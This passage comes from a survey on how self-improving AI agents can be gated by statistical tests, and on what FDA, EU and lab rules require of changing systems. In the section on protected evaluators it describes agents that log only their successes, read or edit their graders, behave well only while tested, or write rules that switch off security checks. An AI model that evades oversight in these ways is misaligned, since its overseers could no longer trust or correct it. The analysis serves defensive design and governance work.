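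In another series, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. Both rules found it on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and gained 57 points, but 42 percent of the usual rule's updates brought no real gain. On the largest model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation between runs, while the usual rule gained an average of 54 points with a standard deviation of 30. When the planted instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 of the 18 available points and the usual rule gained all 18.

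These planted gains are far larger than most improvements to a mature agent. If the test uses each of the 40 problems once, a candidate must lead by at least eight problems (20 percentage points) to be adopted. A larger problem set helps only partly, because with $\lambda = 0.5$, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the problems on which the versions disagree. The test will therefore usually reject a candidate that wins 60 percent of them, even though it is a real improvement.

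The 5 percent guarantee also applies to each decision separately, not to the run as a whole. If an agent tests a hundred worthless candidates, it may adopt five on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of adopting at least one can be as high as 99.4 percent. The proof also assumes that the problems are a fair test of the candidate. A proposer that has learned from earlier results on the same 40 problems may produce edits that help only on those problems. ZayxShawn leaves this effect to experiment and notes that the test cannot certify gains that its problems do not measure.

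### One error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues control the error over the whole run. They fix a total error budget $\delta$ and give the $k$-th attempt the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta.$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac1k - \frac{1}{k+1}$, neighbouring terms cancel and the sum equals $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first attempt may err with probability 0.025, the second with 0.0083 and the hundredth with 0.000005. The developer does not have to fix the number of attempts in advance.

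In each attempt, the agent may first use development data freely to find a promising candidate. The developer then freezes the candidate, the current version, the score and the test, and records the attempt's share of the budget as used. No one collects the confirmation data until this is done. Failed and interrupted attempts also count against the budget.

If the score is fixed, let $U(s)$ be its expected value for version $s$. By the theorem, the probability of *ever* accepting an update that does not raise $U$ is at most $\delta$. This follows because, given everything that happened before attempt $k$, a candidate that does not raise $U$ passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and the $\alpha_k$ sum to at most $\delta$. The attempts need not be independent, so the agent may use earlier results to choose its next candidate. If nothing else changes the system, the probability that $U$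 never falls during the run is at least 0.95. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will accept any update.

Wu and colleagues ran the full procedure on an image classifier for two attempts, each with 25,000 pairs of answers. The first candidate was 11.9 points better than the current version and replaced it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development data but lost 0.02 in confirmation, so the first stayed in place. The development gain probably came from choosing the best of several candidates on the same images.

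Two attempts are too few to estimate error rates reliably, so they also simulated thousands of longer runs. In one experiment, a program chose how finely to divide the interval when calculating 36 integrals and was scored on the share it got right. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each policy.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a non-improving update | Final score | Pairs of results used per run |
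|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen on eight pairs | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a test at 5 percent each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a shared budget of 5 percent | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation clearly helped, but the shared budget did no better than an ordinary 5 percent test at each attempt. With a stricter definition of a correct integral, even the quick screen produced no errors.

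A second set of simulations compared the two confirmation rules. Between 3.4 and 4.0 percent of runs with the ordinary test accepted a non-improving update, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 percent under the shared budget. Nearly all of the difference came from updates with no effect, which do no direct damage. The shared budget also missed more real improvements. In the setting with the smallest gains, it accepted 0.32 per run, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary test. On this evidence, the shared budget is worth using when a bad update would be serious or hard to reverse, and much less so when the developer can easily restore the previous version.

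### What the evidence costs

For a true gain of $\mu$ on a score between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a test with a fixed number of pairs succeeds with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

For a gain of 0.02 and a 90 percent chance of success, the factor in front is 5,000. At the first attempt, the bracket is $(1.92+1.52)^2 \approx 11.8$, which gives about 59,000 pairs. At the hundredth it is $(3.50+1.52)^2 \approx 25.1$, which gives about 126,000.

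| Attempt | Error allowed | Pairs needed, from the formula | Pairs needed if versions disagree on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 59,000 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 92,000 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 126,000 | 8,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 158,000 | 10,900 |

The formula is conservative because it allows for the most variable scores possible. The last column uses the standard normal approximation for a candidate that succeeds where the current version fails on 6 percent of tasks, and fails where the current version succeeds on 4 percent. A developer who tests small edits can therefore avoid most of the testing by looking only at tasks on which the two versions disagree.

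By the formula, the number of pairs an attempt needs depends much less on how many attempts came before it than on the size of the gain. The thousandth attempt needs about 2.7 times as many pairs as the first, while halving the gain quadruples the number. Even so, a hundred attempts sized for a gain of 0.02 would need about 11 million pairs in total, which is feasible for a classifier that answers in milliseconds but not for a coding agent that works for an hour on each task.

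Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one attempt has a fixed upper limit, and the shares of the budget add up to a finite total, the system accepts only finitely many updates, however long it runs. Statisticians call the underlying problem alpha-death. The system can escape it by collecting more evidence at later attempts, but not by starting a new budget, because the 5 percent would then no longer cover the whole run.

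### Three gates that rest on other assumptions

A changed agent may also change the tasks it meets and the data it collects, and a test on a fixed task distribution does not measure these effects. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to account for them. The architecture freezes the language model and lets the agent edit the software around it. A gate runs the agent with and without each edit on the same tasks, calculates a lower confidence limit on the gain, and subtracts a penalty proportional to how far the edit shifts the reward distribution. It accepts the edit if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss.

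The penalty is only as accurate as the assumed bound on how much an edit can shift the data. Sengupta states that each statistical component comes from published work, but that nobody has proved the combination safe when the agent generates its own edits and data. The main experiments omitted this gate because it took too long to run. The reported improvements, from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34 solved tasks out of 52, therefore come from other parts of the architecture.

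*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a condition for accepting an edit when an agent learns mainly from its failures. Let $Z$ be the share of tasks the agent currently fails, $L$ the edit's contribution to overall reward through those tasks, and $\delta_R$ the largest permitted average change, up or down, on the tasks it already handles. Then

$$\text{overall gain} \;\ge\; L - (1-Z)\,\delta_R.$$

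If the agent fails 30 percent of tasks and $\delta_R$ is 0.05, losses on the other tasks could lower the average reward by up to $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$. To offset this, the average improvement on failed tasks has to exceed 0.035/0.3, or about 0.12. With enough validation data at each step, the guaranteed gains add up over the whole run, even if the steps are not independent. This requires a fixed reward and task distribution. If the tasks drift, the guarantee shrinks by the accumulated drift.

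Under this rule, a good agent eventually reaches a point where no edit can qualify. An agent with an expected reward of 0.96 can gain at most 0.04, but the rule sets aside $0.96 \times 0.05 = 0.048$ for possible losses. A second rule avoids this by measuring the losses each candidate causes. Limited validation data can stop progress much earlier. In an experiment with data science problems, only 2 of 288 proposed edits passed validation, although between 26 and 39 percent met the target on separate audit tasks, depending on how the agent generated them.

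A developer can try to bound everything the system could become instead of testing each version separately. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when such a system can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples. The answer depends on capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree $d$, used to divide points on a line into two classes, can do this for $d+1$ points. If an agent raises the degree whenever its score improves, and nothing limits the degree, it will eventually be able to fit any data, including noise. The researchers prove that learning remains possible for every distribution of data if and only if the family of all predictors the agent can reach under its own rules has a capacity below some fixed limit.

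Their gate therefore accepts an edit only if the new version stays inside a family of capacity $K$ chosen in advance and its error on $n$ validation examples is lower than the current version's by more than $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{K/n}$. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The same validation examples can be reused for any number of edits, because $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap between validation error and true error for the whole family at once. If the error starts at 0.30, the best possible is 0.10 and $\tau$ is 0.01, the system can accept at most 20 edits.

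The theorem is hard to apply because $K$ can be very large. Ignoring constants, a capacity of 1,000 and a million validation examples give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.03, so an edit has to improve the score by more than 6 points. The capacity of a coding agent that can write arbitrary programs is unknown and presumably far larger. The theorem is more useful as a warning against letting a system enlarge itself whenever doing so raises its score on a finite test.

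| Gate | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | Each rewrite is better than continuing to search | True and consistent axioms for the machine, environment and utility |
| ZayxShawn's PACE | A worthless candidate passes with probability at most 5% | The test problems are fair to each new candidate |
| Wu and colleagues' error budget | With 95% probability, no accepted update fails to raise the score | Valid new evidence for each attempt, one fixed score, a protected budget |
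| Sengupta's edit gate | No proven guarantee for the complete loop | A known bound on how edits shift the data |
| *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* | Guaranteed gains add up, with a stated probability | Fixed reward and tasks, refreshed reference data after each update |
| Wang and colleagues' capacity gate | Each accepted edit lowers true error by at least $\tau$, with a stated probability | Independent examples from one fixed distribution, a capacity limit set in advance |

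### Making robustness the declared score

All of these gates certify improvement, or a limited loss, on a score that someone specified. If the score counts only finished programming tasks, an update can pass every test and still make the coding agent easier to mislead, so the developer has to include robustness in the score.

When disturbances are random, each observation consists of a task and a perturbation drawn from the stated distribution, and both versions of the agent are tested on the same pair. The score is 1 if the agent respects all permissions and 0 otherwise. The theorem of Wu and colleagues then applies unchanged, but only to the average score over that distribution. An update can raise this average even if it makes the agent better at resisting false memories but worse at resisting misleading web pages, so the developer may want a separate score for each entry point.

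Testing with adversarial disturbances takes more care, because a candidate can resist the attacks that worked against the current version without being more robust. A fair comparison requires a new, equally strong search for attacks on each version, and even that doesn't establish a lower bound on the margin.

Most useful updates leave robustness about the same, so a gate that accepts only updates with a proven gain in robustness would reject nearly all of them. A stability claim only requires a property to stay within limits, so the developer can instead test every version against the same absolute limit. To show at attempt $k$ that violations occur in fewer than 1 percent of perturbed runs, the agent needs $\ln(1/\alpha_k)/0.01005$ runs without a violation. That is 368 runs at the first attempt and 1,216 at the hundredth, far fewer than it takes to prove a small gain.

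These tests will also reject some good versions. An agent that violates permissions in only 0.1 percent of runs has a 69 percent chance of passing the first test and a 30 percent chance of passing the hundredth. Longer tests that tolerate a few violations reject fewer good versions. If the claim covers 50 rounds of self-modification, each run includes all 50, and the hundredth test takes about 60,000 rounds in total. The copies must also use the same acceptance rule as the real agent during those rounds, or the developer is testing a different system.

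The developer can require an update both to improve capability and to stay within a robustness limit, and can run each test at the full level $\alpha_k$ instead of splitting it between them. An update that breaks the robustness limit is accepted only if it passes the robustness test, and the probability of that is at most $\alpha_k$ regardless of the capability test's result. The same reasoning applies to an update that stays within the robustness limit but does not improve capability.

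### Small permitted losses

Comparing each candidate only with the version before it, and allowing a small loss each time, can let the losses add up. Medical statisticians call the same problem bio-creep in drug trials. If each trial tests only whether a new drug is not much worse than the last approved one, then after several trials the newest drug can be much worse than the original.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic models. A candidate model could lose up to 0.05 in either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) if it improved on the other. The simulated developer proposed models that were 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, alternating which measure got worse.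 Each step was permissible, but every two steps lowered both measures by 0.0125.

| Candidate compared with | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| The last approved model only | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| The original model only | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| All earlier approved models, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.781 |

Comparing candidates only with the original model prevented the decline here, but a system that has improved can still lose all its gains under this policy. In another simulation, where proposals rose and fell in quality, it finished at 0.749 on both measures, while the policy that compared each candidate with every approved predecessor finished at 0.799.

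If each update to the coding agent is allowed to raise the violation rate by 0.2 percentage points, a hundred updates could raise it from 2 to 22 percent, even if every test gives the correct answer. Sengupta's gate has the same weakness because it tolerates a small loss at every edit. An absolute limit avoids this problem. In the earlier recursion, the multiplier $a$ starts at 0.98 and rises by 0.001 a round. A gate that permits that increase each round would let $a$ pass 1, while a fixed limit of 0.99 would block the eleventh update.

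Comparing a new version with earlier ones also works only if their relative performance stays the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a setting in which bad candidates looked better at certain times. There, the policy with an error budget averaged 0.687 on both measures, against about 0.71 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such procedures control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same throughout. A developer who adds a new family of perturbations to the tests also changes the score, so earlier acceptances provide no evidence about the new score. The current version has to pass the new tests before it can serve as a reference.

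### The protected evaluator and budget

The Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher because it must first prove that the rewrite has good consequences. The statistical gates lack this protection, so Wu and colleagues assume that no update can alter the evaluator, the access to confirmation data, the code that runs the test or the budget record. If an update can alter any of these, the theorem no longer applies.

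If the error budget restarts after every reboot, each restart allows another 5 percent chance of error, so after 20 restarts the chance of at least one bad update could be 64 percent if the periods are independent. An incomplete log is worse because an agent that records only its successes can test a hundred worthless candidates, each at the first attempt's level of 0.025. It then has up to a 92 percent chance of getting one accepted, and the log will show a single valid test.

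An agent that can read its evaluator can do as much damage as one that can edit it. If the agent sees the confirmation tasks before it proposes an update, it can store the answers, and the test then measures memory. Hiding the answers would not fully solve the problem, because the impossibility proof by Moser and colleagues requires only candidates whose behaviour can depend on the gate's decision. An agent that recognises a test and behaves well until it is accepted meets that condition, and more test runs would not expose it.

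Recent designs are meant to enforce this separation. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) extends the ban to the system's permissions and audit logs, and recommends keeping graders and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. It also cites evidence that a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write permanent rules that switch off security checks. A read-only grader would not stop this unless it tested for those checks.

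*Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, puts many of these precautions into practice. Its grader runs in a separate sandbox, the agent never has access to the private test data, and the system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. A person reviews any unusually large gain, which is sensible because a fault in the grader often looks like a breakthrough. Although isolation kept the agent from changing the graders, two of those written by the system's operators had flaws that remained exploitable for a full iteration.

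The logic of a gate is easier to verify than its inputs. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate with 72 possible combinations of inputs, few enough that its developers could check them all. The gate always rejects ties, regressions and results that come only from an outdated test suite, and the improver cannot edit the acceptance criteria. Checking every combination proves that the decision rule works as specified, but the rule will still accept a bad update if a faulty test shows a gain that did not occur.

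No evaluator can stay fixed forever, because the agent will acquire abilities that the old tests do not cover. But if the agent may revise the gate, something else has to check the revision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully resolve this regress. They suggest an unchangeable gate, outside enforcement, or another gate that admits only revisions that preserve the original limit.

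*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that developers check such revisions by freezing a set of candidates and judging each one with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference. Suppose the coding agent's new test suite accepts 12 edits that the old one rejected. If the reference finds permission violations in nine of them, the revision has weakened the gate, even if the agent's score rises afterwards. The reference has to stay out of the agent's reach, and a person outside the loop should decide when to replace it.

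## What regulators and outside reviewers require of systems that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to an AI medical device in advance, but only if it also approves the tests for those changes. It has detailed guidance on the process. European law on the robustness of AI covers more kinds of product in much less detail, and its main duties do not apply yet. AI laboratories mostly decide for themselves when a new version needs another assessment.

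### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A medical device manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, lets manufacturers make changes without applying again if the changes are in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorised along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) sets out what a plan should contain. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow their plans once the FDA has authorised them.

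The first part of a plan lists the changes. The FDA recommends including only a few specific ones, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy or accepting images from more camera models. All must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often changes will happen, whether every device will receive the same ones, and whether people or software will install them. The FDA will consider devices that update themselves automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of these updates.

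The second part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change. The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a version fails, the manufacturer does not release it and records the failure, but may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something outside the plan. Repeating the test is reasonable if, for example, a scanner broke, but each repeat gives a version that should fail another chance to pass, and the FDA does not ask manufacturers to limit the total chance of a false pass across attempts.

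The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The protocol must also compare each new version with the original device and the last modified one, which guards against small losses that add up. A similar safeguard applies to competitors, since many devices reach the US market through comparison with an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared a modified version in a later application.

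The FDA gives hypothetical examples of changes that need a new application. In one, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor and finds that it can now predict a crisis. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this improvement. In another, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a change that is in the plan but judges the results against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol. That also requires a new application, however well the retrained model performs. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. The evaluator and the update procedure therefore stay fixed between reviews, as the statistical gates for self-modifying systems require.

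The FDA is less exact about disturbances. It asks how manufacturers will test difficult cases, represent different patients and hospitals, and prevent malicious tampering with data. It does not specify how large a disturbance should be or over how many updates a tester should follow its effect. To follow effects over time, it relies mainly on monitoring after release, with criteria for returning devices to an earlier version where applicable. Monitoring can limit the damage from slow drift, but a failure may affect patients before it is detected.

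A similar plan could work for the coding agent. The developer might declare that the agent can change up to 20 lines of its instruction file each week, cannot change its permission filter or test suite, and must pass a fixed set of perturbed runs before each new version goes into use. The 20-line limit would achieve little alone, because one line can make the agent skip every security check, so the plan must also restrict what an edit can do.

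### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attacks by unauthorised third parties. Where appropriate, protections must cover poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

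The Act covers both accidental and adversarial disturbances, at several points where they can enter a system, but it doesn't specify their size, duration or required coverage. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of robustness that the provider tested. The Act defines no unit for robustness, so two providers could report levels that can't be compared.

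A separate rule requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. This rule clearly covers a model that retrains on its own output. It may not cover an agent with frozen weights that saves an unsafe skill, because lawyers could dispute both whether the agent "continues to learn" and whether a permission bypass is a "biased output". The rule on attacks may not apply either, since no third party is involved when an agent's own evaluator selects a harmful update. If neither applies, only the general duty of resilience to errors remains, and it is the vaguest of the three.

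*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in these provisions and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

The Act has a short version of a change control plan. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a "substantial modification" and need no new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The article does not require the detailed protocol that the FDA recommends.

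### EU duties in force in December 2026

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for stand-alone high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for high-risk systems under EU product safety law | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
| Article 15, for systems already on the market at those dates | Applies only after a significant change in design, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
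| Article 55, which requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force |

The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up the responsible authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay is meant to give companies the standards before the duties begin. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause in AI regulation.

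The regulation does not settle whether an agent's updates to itself count as changes in design under the exemption for existing systems. A provider could argue that they do not, because the ability to update was part of the original design. But an update that rewrites the agent's permission rules changes the product as much as an engineer's edit would. This second argument is stronger, at least for updates to the evaluator or the update procedure, since these determine what every later version can become.

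### Robustness standards and aviation

*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to Article 15, refers developers to the ISO/IEC 24029 standards on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, from 2021, distinguishes statistical methods, which measure performance on samples, from formal methods, which prove a property over a whole set of inputs, and empirical methods, which rely on trials and expert judgement. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods for checking, for example, whether a network's output stays the same across a stated range of inputs and whether a system the network controls can reach an unsafe state.

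A tester who follows the formal methods has to state the type and size of disturbance, because a proof needs a defined set of disturbances to cover. But stability in these standards is a property of one trained network, so a proof does not carry over to later versions.

Checklists can leave out even the size of the disturbance. One yes-or-no item in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* covers whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider who tried one mild disturbance could truthfully answer yes.

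Article 15 applies to aircraft indirectly, because the Digital Omnibus requires European Union regulators to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already gone into more technical detail in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. EASA asks applicants to analyse how much the trained model changes when the training data change slightly, and to verify how much the model's output changes when its input does. The second check has to cover the full range of conditions in which the model will operate, and applicants also have to test the model under adverse conditions. They can support their stability claims with statistical tests and, where practical, formal proofs.

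This guidance is unusually relevant to self-modifying systems because it calls for perturbing the training data as well as the inputs. However, it covers only models whose training ends before approval, so it excludes learning in flight. That exclusion is understandable given how adaptive controllers behaved in flight tests.

### When a laboratory reassesses a model

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. The threshold was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to new frontier models, agents that substantially raised the level of capability,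 and significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model.

These triggers suit a company that releases a few large models a year. An agent that accepts one small update a day would go through about 180 versions in six months, and perhaps none of the updates would count as significant. Under both frameworks, the companies tested models for dangerous capabilities and tried to break the safeguards, but neither framework required them to disturb a model and follow the effect through later updates.

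OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement has a related gap. One way to reach it was to produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time a similar advance took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This criterion measures the speed of progress, which in Burtsev's model of AI research does not determine whether a small deviation fades or grows.

Outside reviews have so far also concentrated on speed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment of its pace of work and justified the redactions by saying that the evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques. To assess stability, reviewers would instead need saved versions of the system, its evaluator and its update procedure, and the freedom to perturb all three.

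### Thresholds for recursive self-improvement

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, starts from the premise that there is no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to build up through many improvements to models, tools and the software that connects them. If the institute is right, reviewing systems only when a company launches a new model will be too late for some of the changes.

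The institute plans to work with developers, evaluators and governments on risk thresholds and on procedures for monitoring self-modifying systems and escalating a response. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which opens the institute's series on thresholds and safety guarantees, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. It makes sense to focus on configurations because the same model is much more dangerous when it can edit its own evaluator. A perturbation test could supply one of the missing signals for escalation. For instance, if a planted false note has a larger effect after five updates than after one, the developer would stop further updates and call in a reviewer.

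A more detailed proposal comes from China. The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's regulatory proposals for starting from a model's capabilities and catastrophic risks without controlling the separate parts of the self-improvement loop. It proposes five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research | No extra limits |
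| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself fully and recursively | No unsupervised development, and joint international assessment of every experiment |

The proposal would also divide the stages of the loop so that no single system both makes and judges its own changes, and would require human approval for every major change at deployment. These measures would protect the evaluator well. But the outside test required at level 3 could still be short and include no perturbations, so the rules would need to specify the perturbations too.

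### What each body asks about disturbances

| Body or document | Type | Size | Duration | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Different patients, sites and equipment, difficult cases, data tampering | Left to the manufacturer's plan | Monitoring after release | Intended patients and settings |
| Article 15 | Errors, faults, attacks, feedback loops | None stated | The whole lifecycle, without a test length | None stated |
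| ISO/IEC 24029 | Mainly changes to a network's input | The tester states it | Mostly a single response | Every input in the stated set, for formal methods |
| EASA's 2024 paper | Changes to training data and inputs, adverse conditions | The applicant states it | Until the model is frozen | The full range of operating conditions |
| Laboratory frameworks of 2024 and 2025 | Attempts to break safeguards | Depends on the attacker the company assumes | One version at a time | Risks the company has chosen to track |

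Only the FDA's guidance covers a series of versions in detail. The ISO standards and EASA's paper are the only documents that require testers to specify the disturbance exactly, so a developer of a self-modifying system would have to combine the two approaches.

### Freezing a system or approving a range of changes

Some regulators and campaigners want systems to stop changing once they are approved, or to stop improving themselves at all. Their best argument is that evidence applies only to the version that was tested, so a system's certificates and measured margins stay valid if it is frozen. Investigators can also trace a new failure to the system's surroundings, because nothing else has changed. Even the FDA, which favours planned changes, believes that most changes to a device's intended use would be hard for it to judge in advance.

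The argument for bounded change is that a frozen system can become unsafe as hospitals buy new scanners, the mix of patients shifts and attackers find new methods. When the FDA completed its guidance in 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked" and presented change control plans as the solution. Under a plan, a manufacturer can correct a weakness without waiting for another review, and the regulator judges the tests before anyone has a result to defend. However, Feng and colleagues' simulation of shifting conditions showed that updating is not always better.

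The same disagreement exists over frontier laboratories. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, calls for immediate limits. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) argues that oversight could make recursive self-improvement safer and keep people in control. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for predicting the outcome, and analyses the decision to begin as a game in which another party faces the same choice. Rivals can keep changing their systems after one laboratory freezes its own, which favours a shared freeze over a voluntary one.

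Bounded approval works when the developer can describe the full range of changes and test each version before it runs. Changes to the coding agent's instruction file could meet those conditions if the permission filter, test suite and acceptance rule stayed frozen. If the agent can rewrite its own updater, the developer can no longer say in advance what kinds of change will follow, so a regulator has no defined range to approve. In that case, freezing the system until a new review is the better rule.
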